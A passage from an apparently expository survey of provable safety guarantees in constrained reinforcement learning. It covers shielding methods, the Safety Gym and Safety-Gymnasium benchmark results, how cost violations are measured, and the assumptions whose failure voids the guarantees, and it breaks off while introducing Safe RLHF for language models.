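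On ten tasks, VELM had 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE and almost none after the first policy. It also interfered less. On CartPole, it replaced 12 per cent of the network's actions, compared with 81 per cent for SPICE.

The theorem for VELM assumes that the model's predicted range misses the true next state with probability below δ_M. The state after t steps is then safe with probability at least (1 − δ_M)ᵗ. If δ_M is 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. VELM estimates its prediction errors from the largest error in the data, and finite data doesn't rule out a larger one. SPICE has a similar guarantee, but only for its short planning horizon. Neither guarantee covers the first policy, which acts at random without a shield to collect data for the first model.

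| Method | Model | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| KBSE | None, but the dynamics must suit the kernel | A probability for the final policy, if the barrier is valid |
| Learner-verifier loop | Known dynamics and noise | The final network, with a bound on the chance of failure |
| REVEL | Worst-case model built by hand | Every policy in training, including the first, with its shield on |
| SPICE | Learned from data, then made linear | Each shielded policy after the first, for a few steps |
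| VELM | Formulas learned from data | Each shielded policy after the first, for a whole episode |

### Learning from failed proofs

A failed proof can still help improve a policy. When VELM's linear controller fails verification, Wang and Zhu measure how far its reachable states extend beyond the safety limit and use that distance as a loss. If a pole may lean by at most 0.2 radians and the verifier cannot rule out a lean of 0.25, the loss is 0.05. VELM makes small random changes to the controller, runs the verifier on each version, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. VELM raises the weight on this loss until the proof succeeds, as in the primal-dual method, but the violations occur only in the learned model.

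*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* describes training a controller to pass verification for a few steps at first, then for increasingly long periods. Since each update changes the controller only slightly, the verifier can reuse information from earlier checks.

When the verifier finds a set of states that may be unsafe, VESPA traces back to an earlier point where the policy might still have avoided them. It then starts half of the new training episodes from such points, which ordinary training might rarely or never reach.

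On CartPole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Two rounds with the counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them. In the valley task, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The proofs cover the finished decision trees, not the policies VESPA tries before reaching them, and they assume known dynamics without randomness.

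König and colleagues also found that high reward did not reliably predict whether a policy could be verified. None of the CartPole policies with nearly the maximum reward could be verified for all 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27. Some of these policies may still be safe, because the verifier's boxes include states that the cart can never reach.

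## How often are constraints broken in practice?

Most of the proofs so far stop applying once neural networks, estimates and limited data replace exact quantities. Experiments are then needed to show how well the algorithms stay within their cost limits. The most useful experiments are benchmarks, which run several algorithms on the same simulated tasks with the same limit. In a 2023 comparison of eight constrained algorithms, the finished policies exceeded the limit in about half of the navigation cases. Costs during training are harder to compare because researchers measure them in different ways.

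### Safety Gym

The wheeled robot of the running example comes from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. The suite has three robots: a simple point, the wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each has to reach goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. With two levels of difficulty, the combinations of robot and task make 18 constrained tasks. Besides hazard zones, the floor may contain fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The cost is 1 for a step in which the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so nudging a vase counts the same as hitting a pillar.

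Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms three times on each task, with the budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. PPO and TRPO (the trust-region method that CPO extends) were unconstrained. The others were CPO and primal-dual ("Lagrangian") versions of PPO and TRPO. The point and the car trained for 10,000 episodes per run, and Doggo for 100,000. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as multiples of the result for unconstrained PPO.

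| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

If unconstrained PPO finished 75 over the limit on some task, these averages would put CPO about 44 over and the primal-dual methods 1 or 2 over. CPO's result surprised Ray and colleagues because it had done better than the primal-dual method in its original experiments. They attributed the result to approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also tested CPO without its cost shaping, the safety margin that had removed most of its remaining error in the original experiments.

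The primal-dual methods kept costs low but lost most of the reward. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5 per cent of what PPO did. CPO earned 55 per cent, but ended slightly further over the limit than PPO, which ignores costs. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that doesn't, so a robot that stands still ranks above one that does its task well at a cost of 26.

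### Three ways to add up the cost of training

Earlier researchers had often compared cost curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes. Ray and colleagues chose to measure the cost rate, the total cost divided by the total number of steps, because it covers everything the agent does during training, not just separate test episodes. For 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the average training episode is within budget if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

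Like the signed violation, the cost rate lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but prefer the cost rate to counting only the excess over the limit, arguing that equal total costs usually mean equal risk, whatever the limit.

The later C-TRPO paper instead measured the strong violation, which is the total excess over the cost limit, and the ADRC paper reported the fraction of training time that the cost was above the limit. The three measures can rank the same runs in opposite ways. Suppose two runs each have ten policies that act for the same length of time. In run A, every policy has a cost of 26, while in run B, one policy has a cost of 250 and the other nine have a cost of zero.

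| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate (limit 0.025) | 0.026, over the limit | 0.025, within the limit |
| Total excess over the budget | 10 | 225 |
| Share of policies over budget | 100% | 10% |

Run B looks better by the first and third measures, although it includes the only policy that was badly unsafe.

Ray and colleagues also saw a limit to what tuning could achieve. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm discards its data after each update, so it has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The researchers therefore considered algorithms with a memory or a learned model more promising for reducing unsafe events during training.

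### Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer simulation software and added robots, tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. In the new speed tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The budget is again 25.

The next table shows how often the average cost of the finished policies was above 25 on the 20 easier navigation tasks and the six speed tasks. Each average comes from ten evaluations spread over several random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's starting weights and random events.

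| Algorithm | How it enforces the limit | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 20) | Speed tasks over the limit (of 6) | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Primal-dual | 6 | 1 | 63.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Primal-dual | 12 | 2 | 69.3 |
| RCPO | Primal-dual | 13 | 0 | 77.8 |
| CPPO-PID | Primal-dual, with the controller of Stooke and colleagues | 11 | 0 | 71.8 |
| CPO | Trust region | 12 | 0 | 100.3 |
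| PCPO | Reward step, then a step back towards the feasible set | 11 | 0 | 71.7 |
| CUP | The same two steps, with cheaper calculations | 9 | 0 | 137.5 |
| FOCOPS | Cheaper approximation of CPO's update | 13 | 1 | 112.2 |

The algorithms exceeded the limit in 87 of 160 cases on the navigation tasks and in 4 of 48 on the speed tasks. Ji and colleagues link this difference to randomness. The layout of a navigation task changes every episode, so the robot has to recognise danger in unfamiliar layouts, while a running robot only has to control its own speed. On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 per cent lower costs and 45 per cent lower reward than unconstrained PPO.

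Some of the low costs come from robots that hardly attempted the task. When Doggo had to reach goals, three algorithms finished with a cost of zero, but their rewards were 2.0, 0.14 and 0.13, compared with 43.1 for unconstrained PPO. With the car, CPPO-PID did worse than unconstrained PPO on both reward and cost. Its reward was 1.0 compared with 32.6 for PPO, and its cost was slightly higher, at 61.7 compared with 58.9.

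These results give little support to Safety Gym's ranking of the two approaches. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on the same number of navigation tasks, though only PPO-Lagrangian stayed below it by a clear margin on most of them. PPO-Lagrangian fluctuated more than CPO during training, spending more time both far above and far below the limit. CPPO-PID received about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian during training and was far above the limit less often, as intended.

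Averages over tasks can also hide failures. Ji and colleagues report that every constrained algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the speed tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 24.4 over the six tasks, but its cost on the humanoid task was 59.9, more than twice the limit.

### The same algorithm, different results

A published cost depends on the implementation as well as the algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared their versions of four algorithms with earlier ones. On a task where the car presses buttons, their CPO finished at 1.75 times the cost limit, compared with 3.65 and 3.30 times for two older versions. Their FOCOPS finished at 1.21 times the limit, while the original version finished at 6.02 times, or about 150 unsafe steps per episode. The original also earned far more reward, so the two versions differed in how they traded safety for reward.

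One response is shared software such as *OmniSafe* (2023), a modular framework for these algorithms from the same group. *GUARD* (2023), which builds on Safety Gym, likewise argues for testing all algorithms on one platform under the same conditions. This makes comparisons within a study fairer, but results can still differ between studies.

In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested FCPO and four older algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium with the same limit of 25. Three of the older algorithms were also in the 2023 comparison. The table shows average costs from both comparisons for the four navigation tasks, which apparently had the same level of difficulty in each.

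| Task | CPO, 2023 / 2026 | FOCOPS, 2023 / 2026 | CPPO-PID, 2023 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 43.5 / 15.0 | 22.4 / 84.1 | 52.2 / 46.9 |
| Car, circle | 78.2 / 64.7 | 28.0 / 92.1 | 44.9 / 35.0 |
| Point robot, goals | 27.4 / 26.5 | 33.0 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 28.6 |
| Car, goals | 40.7 / 30.3 | 23.2 / 30.8 | 61.7 / 24.6 |

In four of the 12 pairs, one study found that the algorithm stayed within the limit and the other found that it exceeded it. CPO's 2026 result for the car on the circle may be the copying error mentioned earlier. Anyone choosing an algorithm from only one of the studies could easily pick one that exceeds the limit in the other.

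In the 2026 study, 21 of the 40 average costs across eight tasks and five algorithms were above 25. The highest was 285.8, for P3O on the humanoid speed task, although P3O is a cautious method and violated the limits least in the C-TRPO paper's comparison.

Costs also varied a great deal between episodes. CPO's final policy for the point robot on the circle satisfied the expected-cost constraint with an average cost of 15, but the standard deviation was 59. Because costs cannot be negative, a standard deviation this large means that at least one evaluation episode had a cost above 70.

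The training curves, from five runs per algorithm, show violations that don't appear in the final averages. On the two circle tasks, FOCOPS's cost spiked repeatedly, exceeding 100 in some episodes. CPPO-PID alternated between periods within the limit and above it. Sun and colleagues suggest that its controller settings, which come from conventional engineering, can cause overcorrection when applied to a neural network that keeps changing.

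### Starting from random weights

The theorems for CPO, the Lyapunov method and the logarithmic barrier all assume that the first policy is feasible. Benchmark agents usually start from random weights, and nobody checks whether these give a feasible policy. Safety Gym provides robots, rewards and costs, but no feasible policy to start from. Someone would have to design or train one for each robot and task, and algorithms that can use such a policy would then have an advantage over those that cannot.

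A random policy may still satisfy the constraint by luck, as the untrained car's does because the car barely moves. This is less likely with Doggo, because Ray and colleagues designed it to stay on its feet and cover some ground even when it acts at random. Primal-dual methods then tend to increase the cost at first, as in the opening example, because the weight on the cost starts near zero. Ji and colleagues start it at 0.001 for most of these methods.

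An early violation in a benchmark therefore doesn't contradict the theorems, because their main condition was never met. Violations after the first feasible policy are more informative. CPO's exact, penalised update would produce none, so any that occur are due to the approximations. Sun and colleagues report that CPO rarely exceeded the limit after its initial exploration, but the finished policies, tested without random exploration, exceeded it on four of eight tasks.

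Ray and colleagues proposed, for a different purpose, an experiment that would supply the missing condition. An agent learns one task within its budget, then starts a second task under the same safety rules with a policy that already avoids the hazards. The experiment tests whether the agent stays within budget or unlearns this behavior as it adapts to the new reward. Researchers could check that the starting policy is feasible in the second task, then count the later policies that are not.

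### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a finished policy has a probability p of failing in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If a policy completes 1,000 episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent, or about one in 333. That is not enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 episodes, because a policy that fails ten times as often would still complete 1,000 episodes without a failure 37 per cent of the time. Supporting the claim takes about 30,000 failure-free episodes. Ten failure-free evaluations only rule out failure rates above 26 per cent.

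Guarantees about training should be tested on whole training runs rather than on episodes. The wheeled robot's 10,000 training episodes were spread over about 330 different policies, or about 30 episodes each. Even if all 30 are free of violations, the upper limit on that policy's violation rate is 9.5 per cent. A joint 95 per cent guarantee allows at most one training run in 20 to fail, so researchers can test it only by repeating the entire training.

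| Training runs, all without a violation | 95% upper limit on the share of runs that fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The second row shows the simulated car whose rollout-based filter prevented every violation in five runs. This result fits the theory well, but on its own it would also be compatible with a method that fails in four runs out of ten. Ray and colleagues used three runs per task, so even a perfect result on one task could not have shown that a method rarely fails. Pooling violation-free runs from different tasks helps only if the method is about equally likely to fail on all of them.

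When the constraint is on the average cost, sampling noise can also hide a violation or create the appearance of one, as in the earlier example with batches of 30 episodes. In the task of driving a point robot to goals, FCPO's costs averaged 29.8 with a standard deviation of 26. The average of ten such episodes has a standard error of about 8, so a result 5 over the limit could easily be due to chance.

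Like a guarantee in expectation, an average over training runs can hide a single run that fails. A standard deviation shows the spread between training runs only if it is calculated across them. In the 2026 comparison of final costs, Sun and colleagues trained each algorithm with one seed and evaluated it with ten others. Their standard deviations therefore measure how much a single trained network's results vary, but not how likely a new training run is to produce a worse network.

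### From the simulator to the machine

These benchmark results all come from simulations. Ray and colleagues based their tasks on safety problems in robotics but did not try to simulate any of them exactly. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and leave tests on physical robots to future work. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) made the simulation somewhat more realistic. It can repeatably disturb a robot's control signals, sensor readings and physical properties, so researchers can compare learning algorithms with traditional controllers under the same disturbances.

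Constraints on a physical machine are often stricter than a budget of 25 unsafe steps. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 2012 demonstration by Gillula and Tomlin of guaranteed safe online learning on a four-rotor drone that had to stay between a minimum and a maximum height. Leaving that range even for a moment is a violation, since the drone may hit the ground if it flies too low or enter restricted airspace if it flies too high.

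Collecting enough evidence is also much harder on physical machines. If a physical version of the wheeled robot made 50 decisions per second without a break, its 10 million training steps would take about 56 hours. The 59 clean runs needed to support a 95 per cent guarantee would take more than four months, not counting repairs, charging or returning the robot to its starting position after each episode.

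## What can make a proved guarantee fail?

A correct theorem does not apply when one of its assumptions is false. The confidence level 1 − δ allows for unlucky data, but not for a wrong assumption, which can make an agent violate its constraint in every run.

### Constants that nobody can measure

SafeOpt tries only inputs it has certified as safe. It assumes that an input's true score lies between μ − βσ and μ + βσ, where μ is the Gaussian process's prediction and σ is its uncertainty. Several papers, including *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, prove safety if these intervals are valid. In theory, β is the sum of a constant B and a term that depends on the noise, the data and δ.

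B is an upper bound on the safety function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions built from the Gaussian process's kernel. The norm is larger for functions that vary more rapidly. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, know of no way to derive B from what engineers realistically know about a machine. As far as they could tell, every implementation had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4.

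To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The performance column shows how good the final input was, with 100 per cent meaning the best possible input.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
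| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The guarantee allowed a failure rate of 1 per cent. With B = 2.5, the average rate across functions was below that, but 13 per cent of runs were unsafe on the worst function. A low average isn't enough, because the guarantee has to hold for the user's own function. Setting B very high as a precaution can keep runs from starting, which happened in two thirds of them when B was double the correct value. The designer can't find a good value by trial and error either, because the guarantee is supposed to rule out unsafe trials.

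Even with the correct B, the guarantee can fail if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues set the kernel's length scale to four times the correct value, 12.57 per cent of all runs were unsafe. They also report 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for the worst function, but the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the overall rate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Their remedy, LoSBO, certifies inputs with the same smoothness rule that defined the wheeled robot's circle of safe ground, after subtracting the largest possible noise from each reading. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which input to try next, so a bad β can slow learning but cannot make it unsafe. If L and the noise bound are correct, safety is certain. The tradeoff is that there is no proof LoSBO will explore well enough to find the best safe input.

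The Lipschitz constant L at least has a physical meaning, because it limits how fast the score can change. But Fiedler and colleagues added 10 per cent to a value of L calculated from the true function, which nobody can calculate for an unknown machine. They also note that estimating L from data requires trying inputs that must already be safe.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate B instead of L. Their algorithm generates random functions that fit the readings so far and takes one of their largest norms as B. By their formula, 130 random functions are enough for a 95 per cent chance that B is high enough, with 99 per cent confidence. However, the proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones. A safety score with a sharp drop between two readings could have a much larger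 norm than any of the random functions. The method worked on a real inverted pendulum, but the designer still has to choose the range of the random functions' coefficients.

The same constant appears in proofs for reinforcement learning. Vignola and colleagues assume a known B for the robot's dynamics. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M possible models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened budget in all of them. The proof requires M to be large enough that at least one model is probably close to the truth:

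M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of state variables and φ is a non-negative number that grows as "close" becomes stricter. For 10 state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, M must be at least 1.5 billion, even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a worst case and found that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

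### Does disagreement measure error?

Methods that learn a model of the environment usually assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its error bounds contain the true dynamics with a stated probability. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) relies on this assumption to prove that an algorithm called SOOPER is safe. The agent follows a new policy and tracks the cost so far. Before each action, it uses the model to estimate the most cost that its safe baseline policy could incur if it took over after that action. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches the budget, the baseline takes over immediately.

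Suppose the wheeled robot has spent 12 steps in hazard zones, and the model estimates that the baseline would add at most 10 more on average. With a budget of 25 steps, the robot may continue with the new policy. If the baseline would actually add 18 on average, the expected total is at least 30, which is over budget even if the baseline takes over immediately.

The proof covers this risk by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. The penalty is 5,940 times the uncertainty when γ = 0.99, there are four state variables, the noise is 0.1, β is only 2 and costs are at most 1 per step. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 6 to the predicted cost of every step, so until the model became extremely accurate, the baseline would take over almost immediately.

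For complex robots, researchers usually replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and use the disagreement among their predictions to estimate uncertainty. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls this a heuristic approximation of a calibrated model. The predictions can differ only where training did not determine the answer. If all the networks make the same error, the estimated uncertainty will be low even though the prediction is wrong.

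Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared prediction errors with the disagreement between the five predictors in RWM-U, a published ensemble model of a four-legged robot. Larger disagreement generally meant larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for 100-step predictions. But the errors were far larger than the disagreement implied. In a calibrated model with normally distributed errors, 68 per cent of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but in RWM-U only 4.6 per cent did. If the errors were normally distributed, the disagreement would have to be about 17 times larger to match them.

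The design is part of the cause. The five predictors share most of one network, which limits how much they can disagree. The code also gives them all the same average prediction as input for the next step, so their differences cannot build up over time as the error does. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the share rose to 33 per cent.

RWM-U's developers did not claim calibrated error bounds. They used disagreement as a penalty on the reward, which may need only a correct ranking because the designer can adjust the penalty's weight. A safety test also needs the size of the error, because knowing that one route is riskier than another isn't enough to determine whether either is within budget. Singh studied only one robot and one dataset and did not train a policy, so the study doesn't show how many violations such errors would cause.

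Even the ranking can fail far from the training data. In tests of learned simulators, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement ranked errors reliably only near the training data. An attempt to improve the ranking by also accounting for distance from the data made it worse on new tasks. *UNIQ* (2026) is more favourable to ensembles, citing evidence that disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, though the scale of disagreement depends on the task.

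*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that error bounds can be well calibrated on average and still fail in the dangerous cases. Suppose a robot is near a hazard in 1 per cent of its steps. If the bounds never hold in those steps but hold in 96 per cent of the others, they are still correct in 95 per cent of all steps.

Training a policy also makes the model's errors more harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that training favours actions with a high predicted return, so the policy can end up exploiting the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 candidate policies each have a true cost of 26, the budget is 25, and an algorithm calculates a 95 per cent upper bound on each policy's cost. About five of the bounds will be too low. If any are below 25, the only policies that pass the test will be ones whose cost was underestimated, and the algorithm is certain to choose an unsafe policy. The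 theorems for Gaussian processes avoid this by bounding the error for all states and actions at once, which checking an ensemble on a sample of old data doesn't do.

Ensembles can still be useful without a proof. Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with an ensemble on a remote-controlled race car, starting from recorded drives. In three training runs, the version that enforced the constraint on every ensemble member stayed safe, while the version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. This supports pessimism, but not any particular confidence level.

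### Recalibrating when the policy changes

The simplest fix is to rescale the disagreement to match errors on recorded data. In Singh's test, the correct share of errors then fell within one standard deviation, but not within two. Large errors, which matter most for safety, were still more common than the model predicted.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors. Suppose the robot has completed 99 episodes with one policy and recorded the model's largest error in each. The 95th smallest of these errors is a valid margin for the next episode with probability at least 95 per cent, whatever network the model uses. This requires only that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability.

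Every policy update breaks this condition, because the new policy leads the robot into different situations. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) repairs the guarantee by widening the margin in proportion to how much the policy has changed:

new margin = old margin + β_T × largest change in the policy.

If the old margin is 0.5 metres, β_T is 10 and the policy changes by at most 0.02, the new margin is 0.7 metres. A robot that must stay this far from people may be unable to use narrow routes. The guarantee also depends on β_T being a valid bound on how strongly the errors can respond to a change in the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly assumes a bound on the effect of each update, so both methods still rely on an assumption about the environment.

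A different approach gives more weight to old episodes that are more likely under the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the probability ratios this requires are hard to calculate in high dimensions. The ratios can also become extreme in long episodes. If the new policy is just 1 per cent more likely to take each of the 1,000 actions in an old episode, the whole episode is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. A few old episodes could then determine the margin almost entirely.

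*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) reduces the problem by dividing the state space into regions and bounding the new policy's effect in each. It assumes that the policy changes how often the robot visits a state, but not how wrong the model is there.

The designer can also collect new calibration data. The method in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) needs only a small set from the new situation and adapts the margin to different states and actions. But to collect this set, the designer has to run the new policy before knowing whether it is safe. The wheeled robot could use the new policy in a random 1 per cent of episodes and its safe baseline in the rest, as in the earlier calculation. Collecting 99 calibration episodes for a single update would then take about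 9,900 episodes, almost its entire training.

### Harm that no cost records

Even with a perfect model, the guarantee covers only harm that the cost function includes. Suppose the wheeled robot can take the direct route (reward 20, cost 40), the detour (reward 10, cost 0), or a third route with reward 18, on which it knocks over two vases. The third route also has cost 0, because the designer forgot to include vases in the cost function.

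With a budget of 25, the best feasible policy takes the direct route in 62.5 per cent of episodes and goes past the vases in the rest. It breaks an average of 0.75 vases per episode, or 7,500 over 10,000 episodes, while every statement about the hazard budget remains true.

A larger safety margin makes the damage worse, because the robot does less of the harm that counts towards the budget but breaks more vases, which don't count. If the designer cuts the budget to 10, the robot can go direct in only 25 per cent of episodes, and it breaks 1.5 vases per episode instead of 0.75.

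The cost in the race-car experiment is the energy the car loses in collisions with an obstacle made of tyres. This suits the experiment, but the cost is zero for a near miss at full speed and would also be zero for running over a cable.

The designer could address this by adding a separate cost and budget for vases, but each extra constraint either lowers the best achievable reward or leaves it unchanged. With a budget of zero for vases, the robot has to return to mixing the direct route and the detour, and its average reward falls from 19.25 to 16.25. The designer also has to think of each new cost beforehand, and the agent has to estimate it from data.

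If the cost is learned from examples that people label, its errors add up over the episode, as they do in the Lyapunov method. To allow for a learned cost that is too low by up to 0.01 per step, the designer would have to lower the wheeled robot's budget from 25 to 15. The lower budget is enough only if the error stays within 0.01 in every situation the agent reaches, and people have labelled only some situations. Training also favours policies that find states where the learned cost is too low, because such policies can earn more reward on the same budget.

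Constraints inferred from demonstrations can also be wrong, because demonstrations don't show why a person avoided something. Suppose a person steers the robot around the open floor for 50 episodes and never enters the tunnel. The recordings would be the same whether the person knew about a pit or just didn't notice the tunnel. An algorithm can infer a prohibition only by assuming what the person knew and wanted. If it forbids everything that nobody demonstrated, it will also keep the robot out of a harmless tunnel.

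If several demonstrated policies each keep the expected cost within budget, choosing one of them at random before each episode does too, and this holds even when the cost function is unknown. But such a mixture can't earn more reward than the best demonstrated policy. Wendl and colleagues mention demonstrations as one source of a safe baseline policy, but to improve on that baseline, SOOPER has to add up the cost as it goes, so it needs a reliable cost signal.

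### When the setting is different

A constrained Markov decision process assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the wheeled robot can stop within 1 metre on a dry floor and 3 metres on a wet one, but cannot tell which it is on. If a tenth of floors are wet, a model trained on all of them may learn the average stopping distance of 1.2 metres, which is too short on every wet floor, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. The robot can instead assume that every floor is wet, but it would then have to drive at 58 per cent of its previous speed to stop within 1 metre.

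Memory can recover some of the hidden information. The race car made 60 decisions per second, with delays in both its motors and the cameras that tracked it. Vignola and colleagues gave the network the last five measurements, which covered less than a tenth of a second and increased its input to 45 numbers. They say this only partly solved the problem. A longer memory would cover longer delays, but a model with more inputs usually needs more data.

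Sensor errors are easier to handle if they have a known limit. LoSBO subtracts that limit from every reading, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest subtracting it twice to avoid false alarms. For example, if the threshold is 1 and readings can be wrong by 0.2, a safe place with a score of 1.1 could give a reading of 0.9 and trigger an emergency stop. Subtracting the limit twice keeps the robot out of such places. In the earlier example with a reading of 3 and L = 1 per metre, the second subtraction shrinks the radius of certified ground from 1.8 to 1.6 metres.

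A proved guarantee can fail if the dynamics change, because many algorithms never restore possibilities they have ruled out. SOOPER and SBSRL keep only models that fit all the earlier error bounds. Murali and colleagues do the same with their safety scores so that the certified region doesn't shrink. This is valid if the environment stays the same. But suppose a robot has narrowed its estimate of its tyres' grip to between 0.7 and 0.9, and wear then reduces the grip to 0.6. The true value is outside the range, and further narrowing cannot include it.

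The robot could widen the range over time. If grip can fall by at most 0.01 a week, lowering the bottom of the range by 0.01 each week keeps the true value inside. The designer must know this maximum rate, and the robot has to keep taking measurements just to prevent its uncertainty from growing.

A monitor can look for unexpected changes and hand control to a safe baseline. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such monitors, describes ensemble disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty rather than a full measure of abnormality. It adds that autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, sometimes reproduce unfamiliar inputs well, so their errors give no warning. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of steps will also interrupt about 63 per cent of 1,000-step episodes. The baseline must still be safe after the change.

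Whether a policy meets an expected-cost constraint depends on where episodes start. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 10 from the north door and 100 from the south door. If 90 per cent of episodes start at the north door, the average is 19, which is within a budget of 25. In a building where half start at the south door, the average is 55. Requiring an expected cost of at most 25 from each door would solve this, but might rule out the policies with the highest reward.

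The designer can test a finished policy on the new distribution. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies a fixed controller by running it from independent starting states drawn from the places where it will be used and counting how often it enters an unsafe state. This requires many trials, and the certificate doesn't cover any policy produced by further training.

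Most of these proofs also assume that the robot returns to a suitable starting state after every episode. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively means manual resets, which are hard to arrange in practice. According to Wendl and colleagues, one 2017 method with a safety proof relies on resetting the system at every time step. If a person takes two minutes to reposition the wheeled robot, 10,000 episodes require about 333 hours. Without resets, an episode may begin wherever the last one ended, perhaps in a corner surrounded by hazards, where the baseline is not known to be safe. The designer can require the robot to drive back to the start itself, but this takes time and keeps the robot out of any place it can't return from.

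### A checklist for claims of provable safety

1. What exactly is at most d: the cost of every episode, the expected cost of every policy, or an average over training?
2. Does the theorem cover the algorithm that ran in the experiments? Look for a fixed β, a smaller number of samples, or neural networks in place of a Gaussian process.
3. Which constants must the designer supply, and where did the researchers get them? They may have calculated them from the true environment or tuned them in earlier, unsafe runs.
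4. What does the bound allow with realistic numbers? CPO's bound, for example, permits an excess larger than the highest possible cost.
5. Who supplies the first safe policy and the first data, and do the reported violations include those from collecting them?
6. Did anyone measure the model's calibration near hazards and with the current policy, or only on average over old data?
7. Which serious harm could the agent cause at zero cost?
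8. Does the agent observe everything that affects safety, and what happens if the dynamics or starting states change?
9. Who resets the agent, and could it stay safe without that help?
10. How many complete training runs had no violations, and on how many different environments?

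## Do the guarantees carry over to language models and software agents?

Developers also use constrained reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one response. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness or harm, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a second network learns to predict their choices.

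In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues collect separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm, then train a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second. They use the primal-dual method to train the language model to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost over all prompts and responses within a limit.

Dai and colleagues estimate the cost with a moving average, which adds to the method's usual delay. Suppose each new batch counts for a tenth of the average, and the true cost jumps from 1 below the limit to 2 above it. The average stays below the limit for three more batches, and the weight on harm keeps falling. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the rule for the weight λ as

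ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (estimated excess over the limit).

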